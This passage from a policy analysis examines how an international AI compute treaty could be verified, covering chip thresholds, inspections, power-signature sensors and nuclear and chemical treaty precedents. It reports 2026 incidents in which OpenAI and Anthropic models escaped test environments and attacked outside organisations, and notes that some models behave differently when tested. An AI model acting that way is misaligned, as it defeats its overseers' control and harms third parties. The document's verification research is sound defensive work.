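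time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. An H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.26 million seconds, or 15 days, and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. Scher and colleagues' figures are 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

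The same formula gives the times for larger clusters. The table's last column is based on Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily others could find the clusters.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months | Difficult below about this size |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
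| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3.4 minutes | 5.6 hours | Easy |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips can thus pass the reporting threshold in about two weeks, so at that scale the committee would have to rely on developers to report honestly. Breaking the ban with the same cluster would take two to four years, and a cheat would probably do better to wait for faster chips. If the limit were 1,000 chips, a developer could break the ban in 23 days, well within the 90 days between updates of the register. A limit of eight would double the time the largest undeclared cluster needs to pass the threshold or break the ban, but many more owners would have to declare their chips, and the committee would have to find clusters that are even harder to detect. Sixteen is a defensible compromise, provided that the committee can detect clusters only slightly larger than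 that.

Enforcing a ban at 10^24 FLOP would require more accurate records than Dean and Larsen's log provides. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the log's 6% error amounts to 60,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten hours. The log might still be accurate enough to confirm that a company had moved most of its computing away from research.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

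A fixed threshold permits better models each year, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. Scher and colleagues' figure is threefold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of capability, has a central estimate of six times a year, but its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on the family of models. Barnett cites estimates of between three and 60 times.

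Suppose a capability requires 10^24 FLOP when the treaty takes effect. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, developers could reach the capability with 10^22 FLOP after about four years and would no longer have to report the training run. At a sixfold annual reduction this would take two and a half years, and at sixtyfold a little over one. The cluster limit would weaken at the same rate. To give the same protection at a threefold annual reduction, it would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after a year and two after two years. By the third year it would have to cover single chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as computing power.

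A treaty might slow this decline by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from just two changes, the switch to the transformer design that modern language models use and a better balance between model size and training data. Both bring larger savings in larger training runs. If that is right, part of the historical rate depended on growing computing budgets, and a cap on compute would remove that part. However, the evidence is partly extrapolation and covers only the period up to 2023.

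More recent data, however, suggest faster progress. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Loss falls when training runs get bigger as well as when methods improve, so this is not a direct estimate of algorithmic progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models and pointed out that loss also does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A committee that relied on the older threefold figure could therefore find that its thresholds lasted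 much less than four years.

The treaty could lower the thresholds automatically each year unless the parties agreed otherwise, so that developers would no longer benefit from delay. Somebody would still have to choose the rate, and the available estimates would justify almost any choice between two and 60.

### Hard cases

**Training over many small sites.** A hundred clusters of 16 H100s contain 1,600 chips. If they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but even at a fifth of that efficiency the run would take less than three months. Scher and colleagues' definition treats chips as a single cluster if they are networked to work together, so this would be a breach. It would be hard to notice, because each site looks like a small business with two servers. The definition also caps the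 memory of an undeclared cluster, which makes large models harder to train this way. Barnett lists further responses, such as asking internet providers to look for suspicious data flows or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Competent cheats might evade the internet providers, and relying on intelligence agencies would leave the committee dependent on what a few governments chose to share. Distributed training is probably the most serious of these cases, because a state could prepare for it with chips it was never obliged to declare.

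A model can often do better on a problem if it gets more computing time at run time, and a limit on training does not prevent this. Barnett thinks that dangerous amounts might still need large clusters, which the committee would already be monitoring. But running models is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given test score had fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that prices adjusted for quality had fallen much more slowly, roughly halving each year, and found no further fall in what buyers pay per completed task, because newer models use more computation on each one. Roodman and Bye's measure seems more relevant to a treaty, since a violator would look for the cheapest way to reach a particular ability. Neither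 figure measures training compute, so neither should determine how fast the training thresholds fall. To control use at run time, the committee would need to know what people were asking models to do. AI companies and cloud providers hold some of those records, but customers and governments would object to sharing them far more strongly than to a count of chips.

**Military projects.** A defence ministry that runs its own data centre produces no cloud bills, and its staff may go to prison for disclosing its work. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Barnett suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies and supply-chain records as partial substitutes for full access. These might show that 30,000 chips had gone into a naval base, but not what the chips were used for. Even an honest government could not easily prove that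 it had no secret project. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but those inspectors were mostly counting missiles and warheads, and counting chips would reveal much less about a country's military AI work.

**Models trained before the treaty.** By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest runs above 10^26. Developers have published the weights of many such models, and nobody can recall them. Barnett notes that even a private model's weights are easy to copy, and that no known method can prove that every copy is gone. The best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Scher and colleagues'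 draft therefore accepts that people will keep using old models and bans only further training above 10^23 FLOP. The 16-chip limit does little to enforce this lower threshold, because an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10^23 in about five months, compared with four years for 10^24. Someone who wanted a dangerous model might find it easier to modify an old one than to train a new one.

### Staff and delegation

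Nearly all of this work requires specialists rather than diplomats. The committee would need auditors who understood the chip trade, engineers who could work out a data centre's capacity from its power supply, and analysts of satellite images. It would also need machine-learning specialists to read training code, check estimates of FLOP and test models. Interviewers would have to know the research well enough to notice an evasive answer. Scher and colleagues' technical body also has a division for combining information from different sources, as well as legal and administrative staff.

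Machine-learning specialists would be the hardest staff to recruit. Most people who can judge frontier training runs work for the companies that conduct them, at salaries no international organisation pays. If they came on loan, they would return to their employers knowing a good deal about competitors' methods. The treaty could forbid them to work for a developer for some time afterwards, but this would make recruitment even harder. National institutes could lend staff instead, as long as nobody checked their own country's declarations.

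The committee would have to let its staff receive declarations, compare them with other records, buy images, test models and ask any party to explain a discrepancy, all without a vote. If each question needed consensus, a government could block questions about its own register. Delegates would still decide what parties must declare and what to do when an explanation is inadequate. The treaty's decision rules would determine how quickly staff could adjust a threshold.

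The delegates would also have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate, since a count of millions of chips will never balance exactly. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). An equivalent for AI might be the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run between two updates of the register. For a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, that is about 260 H100s, and for one of 10^26 it is about 26,000. A 1% error in Epoch AI's figure for one quarter's TPU shipments would be 20,000 chips. With records of that quality, staff might notice the chips missing for a secret run at the scale of today's largest models, but they would be very unlikely to notice the number needed to break the 10^24 ban.

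## Powers to investigate

The committee's staff need powers to investigate when monitoring reveals a discrepancy that a party cannot explain. A treaty could give them rights ranging from asking questions to entering a building at a day's notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a site where one party suspects another of a breach), five protect whistleblowers and four provide for interviews.

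The table lists the possible powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it could establish | What it could miss | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Whether there is an innocent explanation | Any lie that fits the known records | Almost none |
| Demand for documents and logs | What a developer recorded about its work | Unrecorded work, altered files | Some trade secrets |
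| Routine visits | Whether declared chips are where the register puts them | Undeclared sites, anything between visits | Foreign officials on the premises |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Who worked on what, and sites missing from every record | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Less control over what its citizens disclose |
| Checks of what chips are running | Whether chips are training a model or only using one | The purpose of the work, chips without sensors | Foreign equipment inside or beside the data centre |
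| Tests of a model | Many of the model's abilities | Hidden abilities, models the developer keeps back | Some risk to the model's weights |
| Challenge inspection | What is at a suspected site | Deleted data, sites nobody suspects | Inspectors at a place and time it did not choose |

### From questions to challenge inspections

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a question about its compliance has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. A government with something to hide will still answer, but its answer commits it to an account that inspectors can check later.

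Documents are more useful when someone outside the company can verify them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, pointed out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to check them. On-site inspections provide some independent verification, and Ansari rates them as usable now, but periodic inspections cannot monitor a site continuously. Since 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, a developer inspected once a month could finish about a dozen forbidden runs between visits. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have ongoing access to the chips.

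Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers them the easiest methods to put in place, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people help to cheat and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Secret projects may need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research.

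To make reporting safer, Scher and colleagues' draft voids non-disclosure agreements that would prevent a report, treats retaliation as a breach of the treaty, and has other parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But it also lets the researcher's home state oversee interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, and few researchers would describe a secret government project in front of an official of that government.

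Evaluators usually test a model by sending it questions and reading its answers, without being able to inspect its internal workings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access. It protects the developer's secrets fairly well, but some models behave differently when they can detect a test. Testing also doesn't measure how much compute the developer used in training, so it cannot replace the other powers.

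A challenge inspection is the most intrusive power. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the host must open the suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call. Until then, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Approving lists of inspectors in advance would stop a host from using up the 24 hours arguing over who they should be.

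But inspectors have to know which sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden sites the weakest part of any agreement, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites using public sources, and governments could do better. Even so, 20 inspections a year would achieve little without good intelligence or a whistleblower.

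### Inspecting a data centre

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 20,000 H100s says it only runs existing models for customers. A former employee reports that it trained a forbidden model last month, and the committee orders an inspection.

The inspection begins with notice to the government. In 24 hours the operator could stop any training, delete its logs and wipe its drives. It could hardly remove the chips while foreign officials were searching every lorry, because the chips fill about 2,500 servers that each weigh over 100 kilograms. Short notice protects the physical evidence much better than the digital evidence, so copies of the logs, or a record that would reveal later changes to them, have to be out of the operator's reach before anyone suspects a breach.

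At the gate, the host examines the inspectors' equipment and keeps their phones. The team compares the building with its declared plan and traces the power feeds and network cables, because an undeclared cable might lead to more chips next door. It then counts the servers and reads the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. If 1% of the 20,000 chips were missing or fake, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A short timed calculation on each sampled chip would show whether it works and runs at the expected speed.

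Next, the inspectors compare the operator's logs with power and network records. If the logs show half the chips idle in a week when the site drew close to its full 28 megawatts, the operator has to explain the difference. But inspectors can't detect a small run in a large data centre from totals alone. At 50% utilisation, a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 1.3% of the 43 million that 20,000 chips provide in 90 days. That is well below the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach with their log. Network records may help more, since chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions.

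The inspectors also pick log entries at random and have the operator rerun the work. If 1.3% of the logged chip-hours are false, 230 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. Reruns seldom match exactly, because small differences in timing and rounding can change a model's output, so the team has to decide how much difference to accept. An operator could also invent a customer's question afterwards and compute a correct answer to it, which would pass a rerun. Inspectors would need a fingerprint of the data centre's traffic from the time of the alleged run to detect this.

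Both sides then copy the disputed records onto two drives, seal them and sign the seals. One drive stays with the host, so neither side can alter the evidence without the other noticing. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. Finally, the team writes a report of what it counted, which checks failed and what the host withheld, and the host adds its comments. The report should leave out code and customer data. It should also leave the verdict to the delegates, since a failed check may have an innocent cause.

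### What verification research has achieved

Several steps of that inspection rely on experimental methods. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud providers' billing records and rough power monitoring are available now, but meters inside AI chips that count operations still have to be developed. Ansari cites estimates that this would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years once the technology exists. In either case, a committee founded in 2027 would have to work without such meters at first.

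Researchers have therefore turned to sensors outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes using a probe to measure the power draw of a single Nvidia H200. A classifier distinguished training from model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, based on 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Training was easiest to recognise while it was updating the model's weights. The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training, and an improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time.

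That approach requires examples of forbidden work, and a cheater may invent a disguise that the examples don't include. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing only its declared work and had a detector flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on 20,000 chips would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and a large training run should stand out because it would set off thousands of sensors together.

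The detector depends on an untampered reference recording. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into the data used to set the alarm threshold could make the detector miss one kind of hidden training entirely. The compromised detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the sabotage. Inspectors would need to control the chip while they made the recording. The experiment used only one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than the largest in use.

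It would be cheaper to put one meter on the power supply of a whole building. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for training, and in the worst case more than tripled it.

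These results are promising, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Other programs with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. It also detects training of any size, so inspectors would still have to find out whether a run was large enough to be illegal.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a way to obtain the missing fingerprint of past traffic. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute hashes of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later select some of the hashes, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false,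 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

The design lets the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months, but no one has built one yet. The device would catch the results of secret work leaving through a cable, but it would not detect the work itself. Someone would still have to stop staff from carrying a model out on a drive.

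Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could probably evade the technical methods until research advanced much further. The 2026 studies make sensors look more practical, but they don't change that conclusion. For now, a committee would mostly need inspectors on site. If even they could not tell what chips were doing, Scher and colleagues would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

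### Managed access

Managed access rules let inspectors check a fact while the host protects unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. The host can also limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances, and have inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random. If the host withholds something, it must make a reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. Most of these measures could apply to AI, but logging off computers would be impractical when those are what inspectors need to check.

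A model's weights need the strictest protection, because anyone who steals a copy has the whole model. Inspectors do not need to see them. A developer declaring a model could give the committee a hash of its weights. Inspectors could later recompute the hash on the developer's machines to confirm that they were testing the declared model. The tests would run in what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean room, an isolated environment for sensitive information, and only the scores would leave. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training facility.

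Customer data could stay inside a similar environment. A computer there would rerun the sampled work and show inspectors whether the result matched, but not what the customer had asked. If it didn't match, people would have to look at some records. This could be done by a clean team, a group of staff who have access to confidential information but take no part in commercial decisions.

Military work is harder to shield because even its existence may be secret. For a small cluster, a chip count might be enough, because fewer than about 260 H100s cannot complete 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A larger site could have a power meter outside its fence. The meter would not reveal what a model was for, but it might show when a ministry was unusually busy, and some governments would consider even that too much disclosure.

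### The risk of leaking secrets

The main objection to inspection is that inspectors would carry secrets to rivals. A valuable training method can be short enough to memorize, so searching inspectors' bags as they leave would not protect it. Inspections have also been abused before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

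Scher and colleagues' draft adds to this risk. It allows inspectors on a challenge inspection to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A French company that showed inspectors its training code would in effect be showing it to the governments of its largest competitors.

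Scher and Thiergart reply that if AI is advancing quickly, the secrets inspectors see may be obsolete within months or a couple of years. This argument holds for a treaty that only monitors development. Under a treaty that halted it, methods would go out of date much more slowly, and a stolen method could help a violator for years. Another reply is that confidentiality rules can work. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues, and states have continued to admit inspectors. But penalties deter inspectors less when their own government has asked for the information.

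The best response to concerns about espionage is to use inspection methods that reveal less. A power meter or a hash reveals very little about how a model works, and a count of chips reveals nothing. But the methods that leak least are mostly still in development, while inspectors can already read logs and question engineers. A government that worries mainly about espionage therefore has a reason to fund verification research before it signs an agreement.

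### Domestic law

A treaty binds states, but companies own most AI data centres, so an owner could usually turn away an inspector whose only authority was a treaty. The law that each party needs for reporting must therefore also require companies to keep logs, admit inspectors and hand over records, with penalties for refusal. It would have to override confidentiality clauses in employment contracts and allow operators to disclose customer records that privacy rules would otherwise protect.

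The United States passed such a law for chemical inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, about 18 months after it ratified the convention. If an owner refuses entry, officials need a search warrant, and to get one for a challenge inspection they must show probable cause. The president may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. If an AI law copied that exception, a president could use it to refuse inspections of almost any leading laboratory. A 24-hour deadline would also leave little time to persuade a judge, particularly if the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service unwilling to reveal its sources.

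Some companies would be subject to the laws of several countries. Malaysian law could give inspectors access to a data centre in Malaysia, but if its American owner kept the logs in Virginia, inspectors would need American law to obtain them. The treaty should require each party to obtain records that its companies hold abroad, and to have its implementing law in force before it receives any benefits of membership.

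### Nuclear, chemical and European investigators

The committee could borrow from two international inspectorates and from the European Commission, the EU's executive, which investigates companies directly.

| | IAEA | OPCW | European Commission, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates | States | States | Companies |
| Routine methods | Visits, cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites | Visits to declared chemical sites | Requests for documents and information |
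| Further powers | Access to other places, usually at 24 hours' notice, under the Additional Protocol | Challenge inspections | Evaluations of models |
| Response to refusal | Report to the board and the UN Security Council | Report to the member states and the UN | Fines and restrictions on sales |

Under a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA checks the nuclear material that a state has declared. Iraq passed those checks while running a secret weapons programme, which was discovered in 1991. The IAEA then developed the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit other places and take environmental samples. A swab from a wall may reveal traces of enriched uranium years after the work ended. AI inspectors have no equivalent, because a chip keeps no useful record of what it computed once the operator has wiped the drives.

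The OPCW's challenge inspections are slower. A host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land and can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. In those five days, 10,000 H100s could complete two runs of 10^24 FLOP. The power may deter some cheats, but no party had used it by 2025, so it is unclear how well it would work against a government that resisted.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales. These rules do not let its officials search a data centre, though the Commission's competition inspectors can search a company's offices.

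The AI Office's first big test concerns two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, it has asked developers whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

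*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, as of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests so far and was still assessing the replies. This was about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the companies themselves had made the incidents public.

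The Commission may also lack jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. An AI treaty should avoid this dispute by expressly covering models still in development, since companies may use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. The committee would lack the Commission's main leverage, control over access to a large market, unless the treaty supplied a substitute.

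### When a party refuses: Iran

Iran shows that a government can keep inspectors out even when they have a legal right of access. It belongs to the NPT and has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and within days Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. A September deal to resume inspections collapsed after UN sanctions returned later that month. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In October Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, urged Iran at the Security Council to grant access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

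By November 2026 IAEA inspectors had still not entered Iran's bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The agency could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and potentially enough for ten bombs, although its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the first strikes began (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

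Iran does not reject inspection in principle. It told the IAEA that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, but that talks could not proceed while the United States threatened to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and demanded that the agency keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to prevent a visit. The IAEA's inspectors cannot force their way in, and its board can do little more than criticise Iran or refer it to the Security Council.

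The four governments also warned that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. Inspectors rely on an unbroken series of checks, and after a gap they can't trust a new count until they have reconstructed what happened in the meantime. The same gap would probably be worse for AI, because in 18 months even 260 undeclared H100s could complete six training runs of 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting models could be in any number of places.

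Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty make refusal to cooperate a breach in its own right, and note that others could presume it to be a sign of a more serious one. The other parties could then stop selling chips to the refusing state and cut off its access to their cloud services, without entering its territory. A shortage of new chips would hurt a state with a large existing stock only slowly, but the other parties could act before inspectors had proved a more serious breach.

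The Iranian case also counts against one part of Scher and colleagues' draft, which permits parties to sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort. A government that expected such attacks might see its register of data centres as a list of targets and keep inspectors out for the same reasons Iran gives. If a treaty allows such attacks at all, it should ban them against any site open to inspectors.

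## Who can start an investigation and who can stop it

A power to inspect is worth only as much as the rule that releases it. A treaty might entitle inspectors to enter any data centre within 24 hours, but if every party must first agree to let them go, a government under suspicion can keep them away simply by objecting. Four rules are common:

- Under prior consensus, inspectors may go only if no member of the deciding body objects.
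- Under majority approval, they may go once enough members have voted for the inspection.
- Under automatic start, one party's request is enough, and inspectors go unless a large majority votes to stop them.
- Under secretariat initiative, the head of the permanent staff can demand access without asking the members first.

A treaty can require a council vote to start an inspection, or let the inspection go ahead unless the council votes to stop it. The choice matters most when members are divided, undecided or absent, because a council that cannot decide blocks the inspection under the first rule and allows it under the second. Negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty argued about this for a long time. They called the two approaches "green light" and "red light", according to *Article IV*, a US government commentary on the treaty's verification rules.

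### The rules in existing treaties

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force, requires its executive council to approve any on-site inspection. At least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote in favor within 96 hours of the request, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain itself, which leaves the council a day to consider the answer. If the council approves, the team must reach the country within six days of the request.

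Once inspectors are on site, the voting rule depends on the step. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban, inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of the council votes to end the inspection. They need majority approval to drill for radioactive samples. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping, the council can overrule them only by a two-thirds vote of its members. An AI treaty could also vary the rule by step, for example by letting inspectors count chips without a vote but requiring one before they test a model's weights.

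The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a red-light rule for challenge inspections, meaning that an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party sends its request to the council and the director-general at the same time, and preparations begin once the director-general confirms that the request is complete. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members to judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Afterwards the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

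The IAEA's secretariat initiates special inspections. When routine inspections leave a question open, the director general can request access to more information or to other places. If the state refuses, the agency's board can declare the access "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it at once. This power has always been contested. *Inspections of undeclared activities and facilities*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, describes a dispute over whether the power covers undeclared sites and whether a state may refuse.

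The table compares these rules with those of the proposed committee and the two MIRI drafts. The last column covers the case where both the suspect and its accuser sit on the deciding body.

| Inspection | What starts it | Deadline for the decision | Other members a suspect needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed committee | No party objects | None | None |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | The United States and China agree | None | None |
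| MIRI draft, September 2025 | 8 of 15 council members approve | None | 7 |
| Nuclear test ban | 30 of 51 council members approve | 96 hours | 20 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | One party asks, unless 31 of 41 council members object | 12 hours | 31 |
| IAEA special inspection | The director general asks | None | No vote takes place |

### North Korea, 1993

The IAEA has attempted a special inspection only twice, according to Heinonen, a former head of its safeguards department. The inspection in Romania in 1992 was easy because the new government had no reason to hide the Ceaușescu regime's plutonium experiments. The agency received the request in May and reported its results in September.

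North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) soon found that the country's declaration did not match their measurements. They wanted samples from two sites that they thought held nuclear waste, which might show how much plutonium North Korea had made. According to his account, published by the IAEA, director general Hans Blix first raised the sites with North Korea's atomic energy minister at a meeting that ended on 1 December. He based his request on an earlier invitation from the minister and did not ask for a special inspection.

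Ten weeks later he used the formal power. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) gives the sequence:

- On 9 February 1993 Blix requested access to the two sites, and North Korea declined.
- On 25 February the board called on North Korea to respond positively and without delay.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT.
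- On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council.
- On 11 May the Security Council called on it to comply.

North Korea still did not open the sites, which it described as military and unrelated to its nuclear research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pyongyang*. It suspended its withdrawal in June. In August it admitted inspectors for a week but let them do only part of their routine work. In September it demanded that the agency apologise, cancel its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account.

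The rule for starting the inspection worked reasonably well. One official could open the case, so no government had to make the accusation in its own name, although the agency relied on American satellite pictures. The board could reach a finding by majority. China and Libya voted against the resolution of 1 April, so a consensus rule would have prevented the finding. But the inspectors did not get in, and no voting rule could have secured their entry. The Security Council imposed sanctions over North Korea's weapons programmes only after the country had left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

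The board took 51 days from the formal request to the finding, which was quick by diplomatic standards. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

### An unused power and a contested vote

The chemical weapons rule favours the accuser more than any other in the table, yet no state has requested a challenge inspection. Governments have preferred milder procedures even when they had strong suspicions. In October 2021, 45 states used the convention's clarification procedure to ask Russia to explain the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Russia replied with questions of its own, and none of the 45 went on to request an inspection.

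From 2015, a joint team of the OPCW and the UN identified who had carried out chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The team depended on a mandate from the Security Council, and Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. OPCW inspectors could still establish that a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it, so the OPCW's members gave the organization the power to identify those responsible.

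In June 2018 Britain and other states took the matter to a special session of the OPCW's plenary, where no state has a veto. Syria, Russia and Iran opposed the proposal, which needed two thirds of the votes cast and passed by 82 to 24 (77%). The secretariat then formed a team to name perpetrators. In April 2020 the team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the plenary suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes this penalty among its case studies of non-compliance.

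If the decisions had required consensus, Syria could have blocked both by itself. Even with majority voting, it took three years after the attacks to name the attacker and four to penalize it. An AI treaty should therefore give its secretariat the power to name a violator from the beginning, because the parties may find it much harder to agree on that power once they know whom it will hurt.

### Why states avoid strong powers

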